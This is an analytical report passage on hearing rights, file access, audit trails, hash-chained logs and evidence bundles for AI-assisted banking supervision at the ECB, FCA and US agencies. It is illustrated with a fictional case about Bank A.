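A supervisor's duties to hear a firm and give it reasons are much older than language models and apply whatever tool the supervisor uses. For the ECB, they come from Article 22 of Regulation 1024/2013 and from a 2014 framework regulation, both included in the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision*.

Before the ECB takes a decision that would harm Bank A's rights, it must tell the bank the material facts, objections and legal grounds, and normally give it two weeks to comment in writing. It can shorten this to three working days in particular circumstances. For its annual review of each bank, it has extended this to four weeks, according to the ECB's *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience*. If urgent action is necessary to prevent significant damage to the financial system, the ECB may decide first and hear the bank afterwards.

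Outside such emergencies, the ECB may base its decision only on facts and objections that the bank could comment on. This is a strong safeguard against AI errors. If the ECB wants to rely on the claim about Bank A's board, it has to put the claim to the bank, and the bank will point to the document that the system missed. The hearing can thus catch an omission that a diligent reviewer would miss. It doesn't help when an AI summary persuades staff to ignore a problem, because the ECB then proposes no decision for the bank to comment on.

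The decision must also state the material facts and legal reasons behind it. This duty covers the ECB's own reasons, and neither regulation requires the ECB to disclose whether a language model drafted them. Once a formal procedure has opened, the bank can see the ECB's file, except for other people's business secrets and confidential information.

A bank that disagrees can go to the EU courts, or first to the Administrative Board of Review, a panel of five outside experts. The bank has one month to apply to the panel, which has up to two months to give an opinion. The opinion isn't binding, but the ECB must take it into account and then withdraw the decision, amend it or adopt it again unchanged. The original decision normally stays in force during the review, so Bank A's shareholders would go without their dividend in the meantime.

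The panel has repeatedly told the ECB that more intrusive measures need fuller reasons, according to the ECB's *Administrative Board of Review*, an account of the panel's first ten years. The panel can also examine the table in which the ECB recorded a bank's comments and its response to each, a simple document that makes a decision much easier to test. But the panel's opinions are confidential, so other banks learn of them mostly through later court cases.

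In one such case, the ECB treated a charge for breaching limits on large exposures (lending concentrated on one client or group) as automatic under national law. The panel thought the ECB had to explain how the charge was proportionate. In 2024 the General Court, the EU court that first hears such cases, annulled the decision because the ECB had wrongly assumed it had no choice and so had not examined the circumstances. No AI was involved, but a bank could raise a similar objection against an authority that had discretion and simply adopted whatever an AI system recommended.

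### The UK and the United States

Under the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA must send a firm a warning notice before it can fine it. The notice must give reasons and allow at least 14 days for a reply. If the FCA decides to go ahead with the fine, it sends a decision notice. At least one of the people who make the decision must have had no direct part in establishing the evidence. The firm can then take the case to the Upper Tribunal, which may consider evidence that the FCA never saw.

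The ECB gives a firm access to its whole file except for confidential material, whereas the FCA must disclose only the material it relied on and any other material it considered or obtained that, in its opinion, might undermine the decision. There is no general exception for internal documents, but the FCA can withhold material on grounds of public interest or fairness, and legally privileged material is excluded. These duties apply to warning and decision notices in most contested cases, but not to supervisory notices, which the FCA uses to restrict a firm's business, sometimes with immediate effect. The FCA still gives reasons for a supervisory notice, and the firm can take it to the Tribunal.

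US courts can set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". They generally judge the action on the record the agency had and the reasons it gave at the time. A bank facing a formal order usually gets a notice of charges and a hearing with an administrative law judge before the case reaches a court. Its main remedy for a disputed examination rating is an appeal inside the agency, which a 1994 law requires the federal bank supervisors to offer.

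In the United States, what belongs in the administrative record is often disputed. In November 2025, in a staff-cuts case published by FindLaw, government lawyers argued that an agency need not even list the deliberative documents it withholds. If courts accept that argument for AI output, a bank might never learn that the output existed.

### Where informal measures escape

Nearly all these duties begin only when a formal procedure opens. In November 2019 Satabank, a Maltese bank, asked the ECB for its file, arguing that supervision never stops and so a procedure is always open. In *Satabank v ECB* (2023), the General Court rejected that argument and held that a bank has a right to its file only when the ECB is preparing a specific decision. The bank still won, because the ECB should have considered its request under the rules that let any EU citizen ask for ECB documents. Those rules have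 exceptions for confidential supervisory information and internal deliberations, so they give a bank much weaker access.

In July 2025 the General Court, part of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), took a broader view in a case against the European Data Protection Board. It held that people can have a right to see their file even when they have no right to a hearing, unless specific rules in the field limit that access. Banking supervision has such rules, so the ruling may change little for banks.

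The duties therefore don't cover a supervisor's phone call, a non-binding recommendation on dividends or a place on an AI-ranked inspection list. The framework regulation also exempts the ECB's investigatory powers, including requests for information, from the right to be heard. If an AI agent at the ECB drafted such requests, as Aveni expects the FCA's agents to do, banks would have no right to comment before the ECB sent them.

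Supervision may also be moving toward informal measures for reasons unrelated to AI. The number of new qualitative measures in the ECB's annual reviews fell from about 700 in 2021 to under 400 in 2025. The ECB attributes this partly to raising problems as soon as supervisors find them, outside the annual cycle. Raising problems early is sensible, but a bank that receives a finding in a letter instead of a formal decision gets no Article 22 statement of reasons and no file. In the UK, the FCA often persuades firms to accept restrictions "voluntarily", which avoids a contested notice. An authority that wants its informal AI-assisted measures to be auditable will have to choose to keep a record of its reasons.

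### Do prompts, drafts and rejected recommendations belong in the file?

Suppose the system first recommended taking no action on Bank A. A supervisor rejected that recommendation and rewrote the prompt to ask for a closer look at the large depositors. The second run produced the four claims and the proposal to suspend the dividend. Bank A would want to see the first run because it recommended no action.

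No court or financial supervisor appears to have ruled on whether the bank may see the first run, and the framework regulation can support either answer. It defines the file as all documents that the ECB "obtained, produced or assembled" during the procedure, in whatever medium, which seems to include a stored prompt and its output. But it also says that confidential information "may include internal documents", so the first run could be in the file and still be hidden from the bank. The word "may" at least lets the bank argue that not every internal document is confidential. That argument would be harder to make under the rules for the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority, where *Article 24 Hearing of persons subject to proceedings* (2024) excludes "internal preparatory documents" outright in sanction cases.

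Supervisors have good reasons to keep such material private. Staff need to be able to try out bad ideas, and most prompts are as trivial as a web search. Firms could also use prompts to learn which words or thresholds attract attention. The US housing department has taken this argument furthest. Elliott (2026) reported in WIRED, in *DOGE Used AI for Housing Policy. The Government Won’t Say How*, that the department withheld more than 100 documents about DOGE's use of AI to review regulations, describing a few as "draft of AI prompt" or "deliberative AI input". Mark Fagan, a Harvard lecturer quoted in the article, agreed that much prompting is deliberative, since working through a problem often takes several attempts. But the department had no apparent legal precedent for its claim, according to Harper in *HUD invents an AI FOIA privilege to hide housing policy*.

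John Davisson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, told WIRED that the privilege exists to protect candour between people, and that computers are not entitled to it. His argument is convincing for the model's output but less so for the prompt, which can reveal a supervisor's thinking as plainly as an email to a colleague. Staff would want to keep a prompt such as "find grounds for suspending the dividend" private, but Bank A would need it to show that the authority had made up its mind in advance.

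How the authority used the output seems a better test than whether a machine wrote it. Under a similar test in American law, deliberative analysis can lose its protection if the agency expressly adopts it as the reason for its decision or uses it as "working law". This standard is hard to meet. The US District Court for the District of Columbia held that an official's remark that the Treasury Secretary was acting "given" certain analysis was not enough. An AI draft that the authority copied into its final decision would probably lose its protection, while Bank A's first run would stay protected.

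The UK rule could give the opposite result for the first run. The FCA would have considered and rejected the recommendation of no action, and that recommendation might well undermine its decision, so the firm should see it. However, the FCA itself judges whether material undermines its decision, and it can't disclose records it did not keep.

The existing official positions deal with public access and record-keeping. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* states that prompts and AI output from staff's work are subject to the UK's freedom of information law if a public authority holds them, and that the authority must search the AI tool if a request covers them. Exemptions still apply, including for much of what firms tell the FCA in confidence.

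The US National Archives takes a narrower view of what agencies must keep. Under its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, prompts that staff save in an agency system and use for official business are likely to be federal records, but AI results that the agency never acts on probably are not. An agency could argue that it never acted on Bank A's first run and may therefore lawfully delete it. That would be a poor reading, since a supervisor changed the prompt because of the output, but the guidance doesn't rule it out.

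Authorities can avoid much of the difficulty by deciding separately whether to keep a document and whether to show it to the firm. They should keep both runs in any case that ends in a measure, so that internal auditors and, if necessary, a court can see them. The firm should get every fact the decision relies on, any AI text the authority adopted as its reasons, and any rejected recommendation that contradicted the decision. Exploratory prompts could stay internal unless the firm has evidence that staff were steering the system towards a result.

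## Audit trails: what must be recorded and what a record proves

An audit trail is the time-ordered record of the inputs, system versions, outputs and human actions behind a decision. A good one lets somebody who has never met the supervisor or used the software follow a case from the first request to the order and its results. If an authority stores only the recommendations from the two runs of Bank A's case, a court can compare their wording but can't find out why they differ.

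### The record of one recommendation

The table goes through the second run, which led to the order. All the entries are fictional.

| Field | Entry for Bank A | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A named supervisor asks for a closer look at the large depositors | Who started this, and what did they ask for? |
| Data snapshot | The liquidity return as it stood on Tuesday at 09:14 | Which figures did the system have? |
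| Documents retrieved | Six documents, and the list of collections searched | What did the system read, and where did it not look? |
| Rule versions | The liquidity rule in force that day; Bank A's internal limits of last June | Which rules did the system apply, and were they current? |
| Model and prompt versions | Exact model, settings and full standing instructions | What produced the output? |
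| Tool calls | Each search and calculation, with its inputs and result | Where did the figures come from? |
| Output | Four claims and two measures, as they appeared on the screen | What did the reviewer see? |
| Routing | To one reviewer in the liquidity team, with a copy to nobody | Why did this person get the case, and who else could have stopped it? |
| Reviewer's acts | Opened the return and the depositor list but not the minutes; 11 minutes; moved the deadline from 30 days to 60, with a reason | What did the person do? |
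| Final measure | The order, its date and who signed it | What did the authority do to the bank? |
| Outcome | The bank's ratio six months later; any appeal and its result | Was the recommendation right? |

An authority can easily record these fields badly, even though most of them look obvious. Banks often correct their returns. If Bank A resubmits its figures a month later and the authority's database keeps only the latest version, an auditor will find a ratio of 121% and conclude that the system made up the 109%. The snapshot has to preserve the figure the system received, even if it was wrong.

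A list of retrieved documents shows an auditor that the system read the full board's minutes. The auditor also needs a list of the collections searched to see that the system never searched the risk committee's minutes. With both lists, the auditor can find an omission the reviewer could not see.

Rules also change, and an auditor can only find that a system applied an outdated rule if the record includes the version it used and the dates between which each version applied. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes AI agents that checked the identity of applicants for a US consumer credit product. The compliance team dropped an extra check for applicants with high credit scores, but a person had to sign off the new policy before the agents could use it. Until then, the agents kept applying the old policy and put customers through checks they no longer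 needed. Internal audit found the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed.

An authority should log both the model name it requests and the version that the provider reports with each answer, because the two can differ. Before *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) could test Gemini 3.5 Flash on questions that people find easy, Google retired the model and redirected its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. In that case, an authority that logged only the requested name would have recorded the wrong model.

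An audit trail must record the inputs and results of each tool call as well as the tool's name. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, ran an agent three times on the same invented data error. Each time, the agent used the same four tools in the same order and decided to escalate the case to a person. But in one run it worded its search for earlier fixes differently and found nothing, while in the other two it found an entry on 50 similar cases. The three runs would look identical in a record that listed only the tool names.

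The reviewer's acts are the hardest part of the record to interpret. A log can show that the reviewer opened the liquidity return at 10:02 and closed it at 10:09, but not that they read it. They may have left their desk, or read a printed copy the day before. The absence of an entry is often more informative. If the order relies on a claim that the board did not discuss something, and the reviewer never opened the minutes, somebody should ask how the reviewer checked that claim. In the American grants case, the fact that staff had not opened the applications counted against the government.

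The software should prompt reviewers for a short reason, whether they agree or disagree with the AI's recommendation. If it prompts only those who disagree, auditors will have no record of why the others agreed.

The outcome is known only months later, but without it the authority can't learn which recommendations were wrong. Outcomes also need careful interpretation. If Bank A gets through the year without trouble, the order may have worked or may never have been necessary. The authority also has to record what happened to firms about which the system recommended nothing. Otherwise it will discover false alarms but not problems the system missed.

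Existing systems seem to record what the AI did much better than what people did about it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed traces of the agent's steps, but only 6 clearly showed points at which somebody could stop the agent, and only 4 clearly showed independent checks of the result. Shi and DiFranzo chose detailed documents, so typical ones probably reveal less, although some developers may have controls that they don't describe in public.

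*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research on AI trading agents and checked each study for five things: time-stamped inputs, stated reasoning, a link from each order to its purpose or authorisation, the model version and settings, and human intervention. No study recorded all five, and the closest recorded three. One person classified the studies, often from summaries, so some classifications may be wrong. Most of the systems are research prototypes, and an authority can demand fuller records from a supplier.

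### Logs that nobody could tie to a case

An authority can record everything in the table and still be unable to use it. In the credit product that Guda and colleagues describe, the system logged every tool call, such as fetching a credit report or looking up a policy. Engineers could use these logs to find faults. But the entries didn't include the applicant's case number from the official records, so an auditor examining a refusal could not reliably find the lookups behind it. This was also a legal problem, because US lenders must give applicants accurate reasons for refusing them credit.

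The remedy was to include the case number in every tool call. Internal audit could then reconstruct the full chain of calls for any case. However, the developers had to change and retest every tool, because none had been designed to record the number. An authority can avoid much of that work by making case numbers a requirement before anyone builds or buys the tools.

A credit application has a number from the start, but supervisory work often begins with a casual question about a bank, before anyone has opened a case. The authority would have to give the question its own number and link it to the case later. A search that compares Bank A with 20 other banks may need links to several cases.

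Guda and colleagues also propose a check that runs automatically before a decision takes effect. It works roughly like this:

1. Fetch every event with the case number. If there are none, the check fails.
2. Look for malformed entries and for gaps in the events' sequence numbers. Either one means failure.
3. Look for the policy that the system applied. If it is missing, the record is incomplete.
4. If the system used a language model, confirm that it removed personal data from everything it sent to the model. If it did not, the check fails.
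5. Confirm that the record contains a decision and at least one tool call, that the links between events lead from one end to the other, and that the system used only permitted tools and current policies. Otherwise the record is incomplete.

The decision goes ahead only if the check returns "complete"; otherwise it goes to a person. Guda and colleagues prove that the check returns "complete" exactly when their five control conditions hold. The proof gives limited assurance, because the last step tests most of those conditions directly and the proof assumes that every tool call passes through the logging software. If a programmer gives the agent a direct connection to a database, its queries get no sequence number and leave no gap in the numbering, so the check can return "complete" for an incomplete record. Guda and colleagues consider such bypasses the main practical danger.

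A fully reconstructable record can contain a wrong decision. Bank A's case, for example, could pass the check with the false claim about its board still in it. The check is worth having anyway because it runs on every case at the time of the decision, when staff can still find a missing document or remember what they did.

### Append-only storage and hash chains

The proof also holds only if nobody has tampered with the log. One safeguard is append-only storage, in which users can add records but can't change or delete them, so they correct a mistake by adding a new record. Some systems use storage media that can physically be written only once, while others rely on software permissions. With permissions alone, an administrator who can change the permissions can also change the records.

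A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any text or file into a number of fixed length, called its hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change to the input gives a different one. In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on the one before:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is the i-th record, h(i) is its hash, H is the hash function and h(0) is an agreed starting value. Since h(3) depends on h(2), which depends on h(1), the last hash depends on every record in the chain.

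A toy version of H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the record and keeps the last three digits. The starting value is 500, and the three records are numbers from Bank A's case.

| i | Record r(i) | Calculation | Hash h(i) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 (liquidity ratio, %) | 7 × 500 + 109 = 3,609 | 609 |
| 2 | 6 (documents retrieved) | 7 × 609 + 6 = 4,269 | 269 |
| 3 | 11 (minutes of review) | 7 × 269 + 11 = 1,894 | 894 |

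Suppose somebody later changes 109 to 101, which makes the case against Bank A look stronger. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 601, 213 and 502, and the mismatch begins at the first record. If the person who made the change also replaces the first hash with 601, the mismatch moves to the second record. To hide the change, they would have to replace every hash from the altered record to the end of the chain.

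The toy function is too weak for real use because a ratio of 1,109 would give the same hash as 109. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces numbers of up to 78 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

However, a person who controls every copy of the log can rebuild the whole chain. The new chain is consistent and ends in 502, so only somebody who kept the original final hash, 894, can detect the change. Deleting the third record is even easier, because the first two form a valid chain without it. The authority should therefore regularly give the latest hash to people who can't alter the log and whom its administrators don't control, such as an outside auditor or another authority.

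The supervisor could also send Bank A the last hash in the bank's case file along with the order. If the dispute reached a court, an independent expert could recalculate the hash from the full file without showing the bank the confidential parts. Each record should include a long random number so that the bank can't work out short entries by trying likely values.

### False entries and missing events

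A hash chain protects whatever enters it, including mistakes. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, another 2026 paper by Khatchadourian, the experiment's logs recorded a "temperature" of zero for calls to Anthropic's models. This setting controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and zero is the least random. But the requests had left the setting out, so the models ran on the provider's default.

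The same software supplied a standard label when it couldn't find a decision in the model's text, and the logs did not distinguish those labels from the model's own decisions. A hash chain would have preserved both errors, just as it would preserve a reviewer's note about a phone call to Bank A's treasurer that never took place.

The chain also cannot detect events that never reach the log. For *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian had two small models carry out 48 runs on simple reconciliation tasks, then deleted either the first tool call or all tool calls from copies of the logs. Repeated runs of each task still matched perfectly because the same calls were missing from each. A format check accepted every damaged copy. A check for the tools each task required caught the deletions in only 24 of the 48 runs, because half the tasks required no tools.

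Comparing the logs with a second record, written separately by the software that ran the tools, caught all 48. The experiment was small and the deletions were deliberate, so it can't show how often real logs lose events. It does show that a log's consistency is poor evidence that it is complete.

Supervisors already have second records of this kind. The mail server lists the letters sent, the data store logs queries, and Bank A has copies of everything it received. Ren and colleagues rank outside confirmation above a system's internal logs. In their fictional example, a trading agent's own books show 3,000 shares, while the broker's statement shows 2,800. For a phone call, the second record may show only the time and length, so the supervisor's own note remains the main evidence.

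### Replaying a record and regenerating an output

An auditor can replay a stored record by going through the saved inputs, tool results and output in order, without running the model. If the record is accurate and complete, this shows what the reviewer saw. Regenerating the output means running the model again on the same inputs, and may produce a different output.

Rerunning a language model on the same input can produce a different answer, partly because the model gives each possible next word a probability and the software usually picks one at random. A different word early on can lead an agent to a different search, and so to different documents. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software choose the most probable word each time, and a fixed "seed" is meant to repeat the same random choices. Neither guarantees the same answer, because tiny rounding differences between computers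 can change which word is chosen when two are almost equally probable, and the provider may have changed or retired the model.

The data may have changed as well. Khatchadourian therefore distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent queries the current databases, from a controlled one, in which it receives the stored tool results. If the agent makes a new query during a controlled rerun, there may be no stored result to return, so auditors need a rule for such cases in advance.

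*DFAH-Bench* ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented cases of suspicious transactions and data errors. On average, 94–95% of the runs gave the most common decision for their case, but only 45–52% followed the most common path of tool calls, inputs and results. With three runs, the lowest possible figure is 33%. Some paths differed only in wording. Still, if a second run gives the same recommendation on Bank A, an auditor can't infer that the first run checked the same things.

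The number of reruns matters too. If a system gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three independent runs will all agree about 73% of the time, and eight will all agree about 43% of the time. A claim that a recommendation is "reproducible" therefore means little unless the authority also reports how many times it ran the system.

A model can repeat a wrong answer, so it also helps to measure how often models are consistently right. The 544 questions in *Humanity's First Exam* come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, they succeeded on 85.8% of the groups on average.

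Most of that drop came from the variants. When asked the same question four times, those five models were right every time on 94–98% of questions. Small changes to the input may therefore matter more to an auditor than repetition of the same input. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already got wrong, and more than half included images, so these percentages don't predict accuracy on bank returns. But one correct answer doesn't show that a model will be right on every similar case.

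Regenerating a recommendation is still useful for testing it. If ten controlled reruns of Bank A's case produce five recommendations for an order and five for no action, the original recommendation was close to a coin toss, and the reviewer should have known that. An auditor can also add the missing risk committee minutes and see whether the recommendation changes. Neither test can replace the stored output, because a new run can't prove what was on the screen a year ago.

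### Legal duties to keep logs

*Article 12, EU AI Act* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act does not specify what the logs must record, except for remote biometric identification, where they must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

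Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change this period, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Like the oversight duties in Article 14, these duties probably won't apply to most supervisory tools. Six months would be too short for supervision anyway, since Satabank's dispute over its file alone lasted more than three years.

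US securities regulation offers an older model. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) long required broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep electronic records on write-once storage. Since January 2023, as Ren and colleagues explain, they have been able to use an audit trail instead, as long as it can recreate any record that someone changes or deletes. The principle that a correction must not destroy the original would suit a supervisor's log just as well.

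The rule applies to firms, not to the SEC's own supervisors. Ren and colleagues also point out that neither the rule nor the AI Act settles whether firms must keep an agent's prompts, retrieved texts and reasoning as records. An authority that bases its own requirements on the rule has to decide that for itself.

### Confidentiality and retention

A complete audit trail brings together confidential returns, inspection plans, whistleblower complaints and the authority's doubts about named directors, so a thief could get all of it by breaking into one system instead of several. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing references to sensitive evidence instead of copies wherever possible. Its append-only log covers prompts, retrievals, tool calls, findings, approvals and refused attempts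 to access data. The paper presents a design and a plan for testing it, so the benefits are still unproven.

A reference to a document is useless if someone later deletes the document or replaces it with a new version. The log should include the document's hash, and the authority should block deletion while anyone may still need the document. An auditor can then confirm that the stored document is the one the system read. If the authority takes different extracts from the log for different audiences, Shi and DiFranzo recommend linking them all to a single identifier for the action.

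An append-only log keeps everything, but data protection law requires authorities to delete personal data they no longer need. Suppose a candidate for Bank A's board withdraws. The authority may eventually have to delete the candidate's questionnaire, but removing its record from a hash chain would break the chain. One solution is to store the questionnaire and a long random number outside the chain, and put only a hash of the two combined in the chain. When the retention period ends, the authority deletes both. Auditors can still verify the chain, but nobody can recover the answers from the remaining hash.

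If a case ends in a measure, the authority should keep the records at least until the firm's rights of appeal have expired, any proceedings have finished and the outcome has been recorded. It can delete records of routine searches much sooner if they led to no further action, unless they belong to a sample that auditors use to look for missed problems.

### Monitoring the reviewers

The most sensitive data in the log may be about the authority's own staff. A record of which documents reviewers opened, for how long and how often they disagreed with the system can help measure the quality of review, but a manager can also use it to find the slowest member of the team. *Accountability Capture*, a 2025 study of record-keeping for AI accountability, describes this as a form of surveillance. Some people quoted in the study saw records as a way to improve employees' performance or to catch any who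 "go rogue". Others said that staff became less active, less focused or even depressed, and one blamed an "Orwellian feeling". These individual accounts don't establish how common such effects are.

Surveillance can also make the record less reliable, because reviewers may behave as they think the record requires. A reviewer who knows that seven minutes on a document looks diligent can simply leave it open that long, and one who worries about standing out may stop disagreeing with the system.

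The audit trail should still include some data about reviewers, because a court may need to know who approved the order to Bank A and what they had looked at. A reasonable limit is to record what reviewers open, change and decide in each case, but not their keystrokes, mouse movements or screens. Auditors and courts could see named entries when they examine a particular decision. Managers would see only team totals and could not use individual timings in appraisals. Reviewers should also be able to see their own entries and add corrections, for instance to note that they read the board minutes on paper.

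## Evidence bundles: linking each claim to its support

An evidence bundle accompanies a single recommendation and links each claim in it to the source, calculation or rule that supports the claim. It differs from the audit trail, which records the steps taken to reach the recommendation. Bank A's audit trail, for example, shows that the system read a list of depositors on a Tuesday. The evidence bundle shows that the 31% in the second claim comes from adding the first ten rows of that list and dividing by total deposits.

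An audit trail can be good even when the evidence bundle is poor, and vice versa. A complete trail may record in detail how a system reached a conclusion from almost no evidence. A supervisor could also put together a convincing bundle a year after the order, and nobody could tell from it what the reviewer saw on the day of the order. A bundle can show that the cited evidence exists and supports the claim, but not that this evidence caused the model's output.

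### The minimum action-evidence bundle

*Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) proposes a "minimum action-evidence bundle" for AI agents whose actions change something in the outside world. Its example is an agent that buys supplies for a company. The table lists the bundle's seven fields and what each might contain if an agent sent the order to Bank A.

| Field | For a purchase | For the order to Bank A |
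|---|---|---|
| Delegated identity and authority scope | The agent's account and the role it acts under | The agent's account, acting for the liquidity team |
| Policy identifier and decision record | The spending rule that applied, and whether it allowed or blocked the purchase | The rule that orders need a signature, and the verdict "hold for approval" |
| Pre-action state reference | The budget and vendor list at that moment | The liquidity return and the approval status at that moment |
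| Proposed action and resolved parameters | Recipient and amount | A letter to Bank A with two measures and a 60-day deadline |
| Mediation outcome and exception path | Proof of approval, or the code of an exception | The reviewer's approval and the changed deadline |
| External side-effect handle | The purchase-order number | The mail server's number for the letter |
| Trace linkage and optional attestation | A link to the log, and possibly a signed proof that a safety check ran | The case number and a link to the audit trail |

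These fields would settle many disputes about who allowed what. In one of Koch and Wellbrock's failure cases, the agent correctly pauses for approval before a purchase. The purchase may have been fine, but the record doesn't show who approved it. In another, the agent uses an outdated vendor record and sends a valid-looking order to a supplier that is no longer approved.

Koch and Wellbrock derived the bundle from 24 papers and standards and illustrated it with one invented scenario, so it remains an untested proposal. They don't intend it to replace fuller records in particular domains, and supervision needs a fuller record. In Bank A's case, all seven fields could be complete and correct even if the order rested on a false statement about the board, because no field links a claim to its source. In this report's terms, the proposed bundle is closer to a well-chosen extract from the audit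 trail than to an evidence bundle.

### What a supervisory bundle must add

Besides the links from claims to sources, a supervisor's bundle needs five things that a purchasing agent can mostly do without.

The legal basis must include both the article that names the measure and the condition that allows it. Under the 2013 regulation, the ECB can use its binding powers if a bank fails to meet its requirements, if there is evidence that it is likely to breach them within 12 months, or if the supervisory review finds that its arrangements and resources don't ensure sound management of its risks. Bank A's ratio of 109% is above the minimum, so it doesn't meet the first condition. The ratio fell 19 points in two quarters, and another fall of that size would take it to 90%. This weakly supports the second condition, since it extrapolates from only two data points. A breach of the bank's own limit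 would mainly support the third condition, since it is not in itself a breach of the law.

Contrary evidence is whatever a fair-minded opponent would bring up. If four of Bank A's ten largest depositors have contracts that stop them from withdrawing for at least a year, the 31% is much less alarming. The system's first run, which recommended no action, also belongs with the contrary evidence.

The bundle should also list documents the system looked for but did not find, documents mentioned in other documents but missing from the file, and collections nobody searched.

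The authority might have considered asking Bank A for a plan to attract more small depositors, ordering the extra liquid assets without restricting the dividend, or waiting for the next return. A sentence on why it rejected each alternative would help to show that the order is proportionate. The General Court annulled the charge for large exposures because the ECB had thought it had no choice.

The bank's reply comes last, since the bank can only answer claims that the authority has put to it. The simplest way to record the reply is a table listing each claim, the bank's answer and the authority's response. A bundle therefore has at least two versions, one from before the hearing and one from after it, and the authority should keep both.

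These additions make the bundle longer, and the reviewer may have twelve minutes to read it. The claims the measure depends on should therefore come first, with the contrary evidence and a list of missing documents directly below them rather than in an appendix.

### Testing Bank A's four claims

The system's bundle for Bank A has six citations, one for each document the system retrieved. Each citation links to a real document.

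| Claim | Linked source | What a check finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The liquidity ratio fell from 128% to 109% in two quarters; the minimum is 100% | Two liquidity returns and the liquidity rule | €6.40bn ÷ €5.00bn = 128%; €5.45bn ÷ €5.00bn = 109%; the minimum is correct | Holds |
| The ten largest depositors hold 31% of deposits | The depositor list | €7.44bn ÷ €24.00bn = 31% | Holds |
| This breaches the bank's internal limit of 25% | The internal limits of last June | The document does set 25%, but in April the bank replaced it with one that sets 35% | Fails |
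| The board never discussed it | The minutes of the full board | The minutes don't mention it, but an annex to the May minutes, which is missing from the file, records a discussion | Fails |

Every link works, but the two claims that made Bank A look badly run are false. The other two, which are plain figures, are true. Without the false claims, the case is that the bank has fewer liquid assets than before and relies on a few large depositors, which its board knows. That could still justify asking the bank to hold more liquid assets, but it is hard to see how it justifies suspending the dividend.

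The reviewer shouldn't just delete the false claims and keep the order. The corrections also don't all favour the bank. A supervisor may well worry more that Bank A raised its limit to 35% when its depositors were already near 31% than that it broke a limit of 25%. But that is a new claim, which needs its own evidence and the bank's reply.

### How a working link can mislead

The June document is an outdated source. Such documents are hard to spot because they are authentic, and logging the version doesn't help if nobody knows a newer one exists. Guda and colleagues suggest that software treat a new version awaiting approval as a warning and send the affected cases to a person, to prevent another case like the outdated identity-check policy. An authority could do the same when a bank submits new internal limits that nobody has filed yet.

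The claim about the board fails for a different reason. One page can prove that a board discussed a topic, but not that it never did. To prove that, the authority has to know which meetings took place and which papers the board received, have the records of all of them on file, and use a search that would find the topic under another name, such as "funding profile".

A little arithmetic shows how much an incomplete file weakens such a claim. Suppose that, before searching, the supervisor thinks it equally likely that the board did or did not discuss its depositors. Suppose also that any discussion would have a 70% chance of being in the file, and that the search never misses what is there. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the board discussed the matter anyway is

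(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 23%

With a 95% chance instead of 70%, it would be about 5%. So the accurate wording is "the minutes on file contain no discussion; the annex for May is missing". This is less striking, but the reviewer can see from it what to ask the bank for.

Selective retrieval can mislead even when every claim is true. The supervisor had asked for a closer look at the large depositors, and the search program returned the passages that best matched that request, which covered how much these depositors hold. The contracts that lock in four of them are written in contract-law terms, so they ranked too low to appear. A second search for evidence against the recommendation takes little computation and would often find such documents. It works better as a separate step with its own queries, because a model that has just generated arguments for an order may produce only weak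 objections to it.

Finally, a source may not support the claim that cites it. For example, a claim may state that the board approved a limit when the minutes record only that the board "noted" it, or may give a figure in millions when the source gives it in thousands. These errors are the easiest for a reviewer to catch, as long as the reviewer opens the source and reads around the highlighted line.

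### Citation precision and citation recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they belong to. Four of the six citations in Bank A's bundle support their claims (the two returns, the liquidity rule and the depositor list), so precision is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%.

In research on AI search engines, citation recall usually means the share of claims that their citations fully support, which is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%, for Bank A. It can also mean the share of the relevant evidence that the answer cites. Suppose a careful supervisor would have needed eight documents: the four good ones, the board minutes, the new limits, the May annex and the deposit contracts. The bundle cites five of them, so this second kind of recall is 5 ÷ 8, or 63%. Only this version counts omissions, but it is also the hardest to measure because someone has to identify all the relevant evidence.

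Automatic scoring can overstate a bundle's quality. A program that compares wording would accept the June document because it contains the 25% limit. It might also accept the minutes, since they don't mention the depositors. Precision would then be 100%.

How much recall matters depends on the field. *LegalPincite* (2026), a dataset for testing searches of EU case law, recommends scoring the precision of the first few results rather than recall, because a few relevant citations are enough in legal writing. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) has models answer a practising lawyer's question and compares the cases they name with those cited in a real judicial opinion. Both approaches make sense for legal research, where one good precedent can settle a point, but recall matters more for a supervisor's file, where one missing annex can make a finding wrong.

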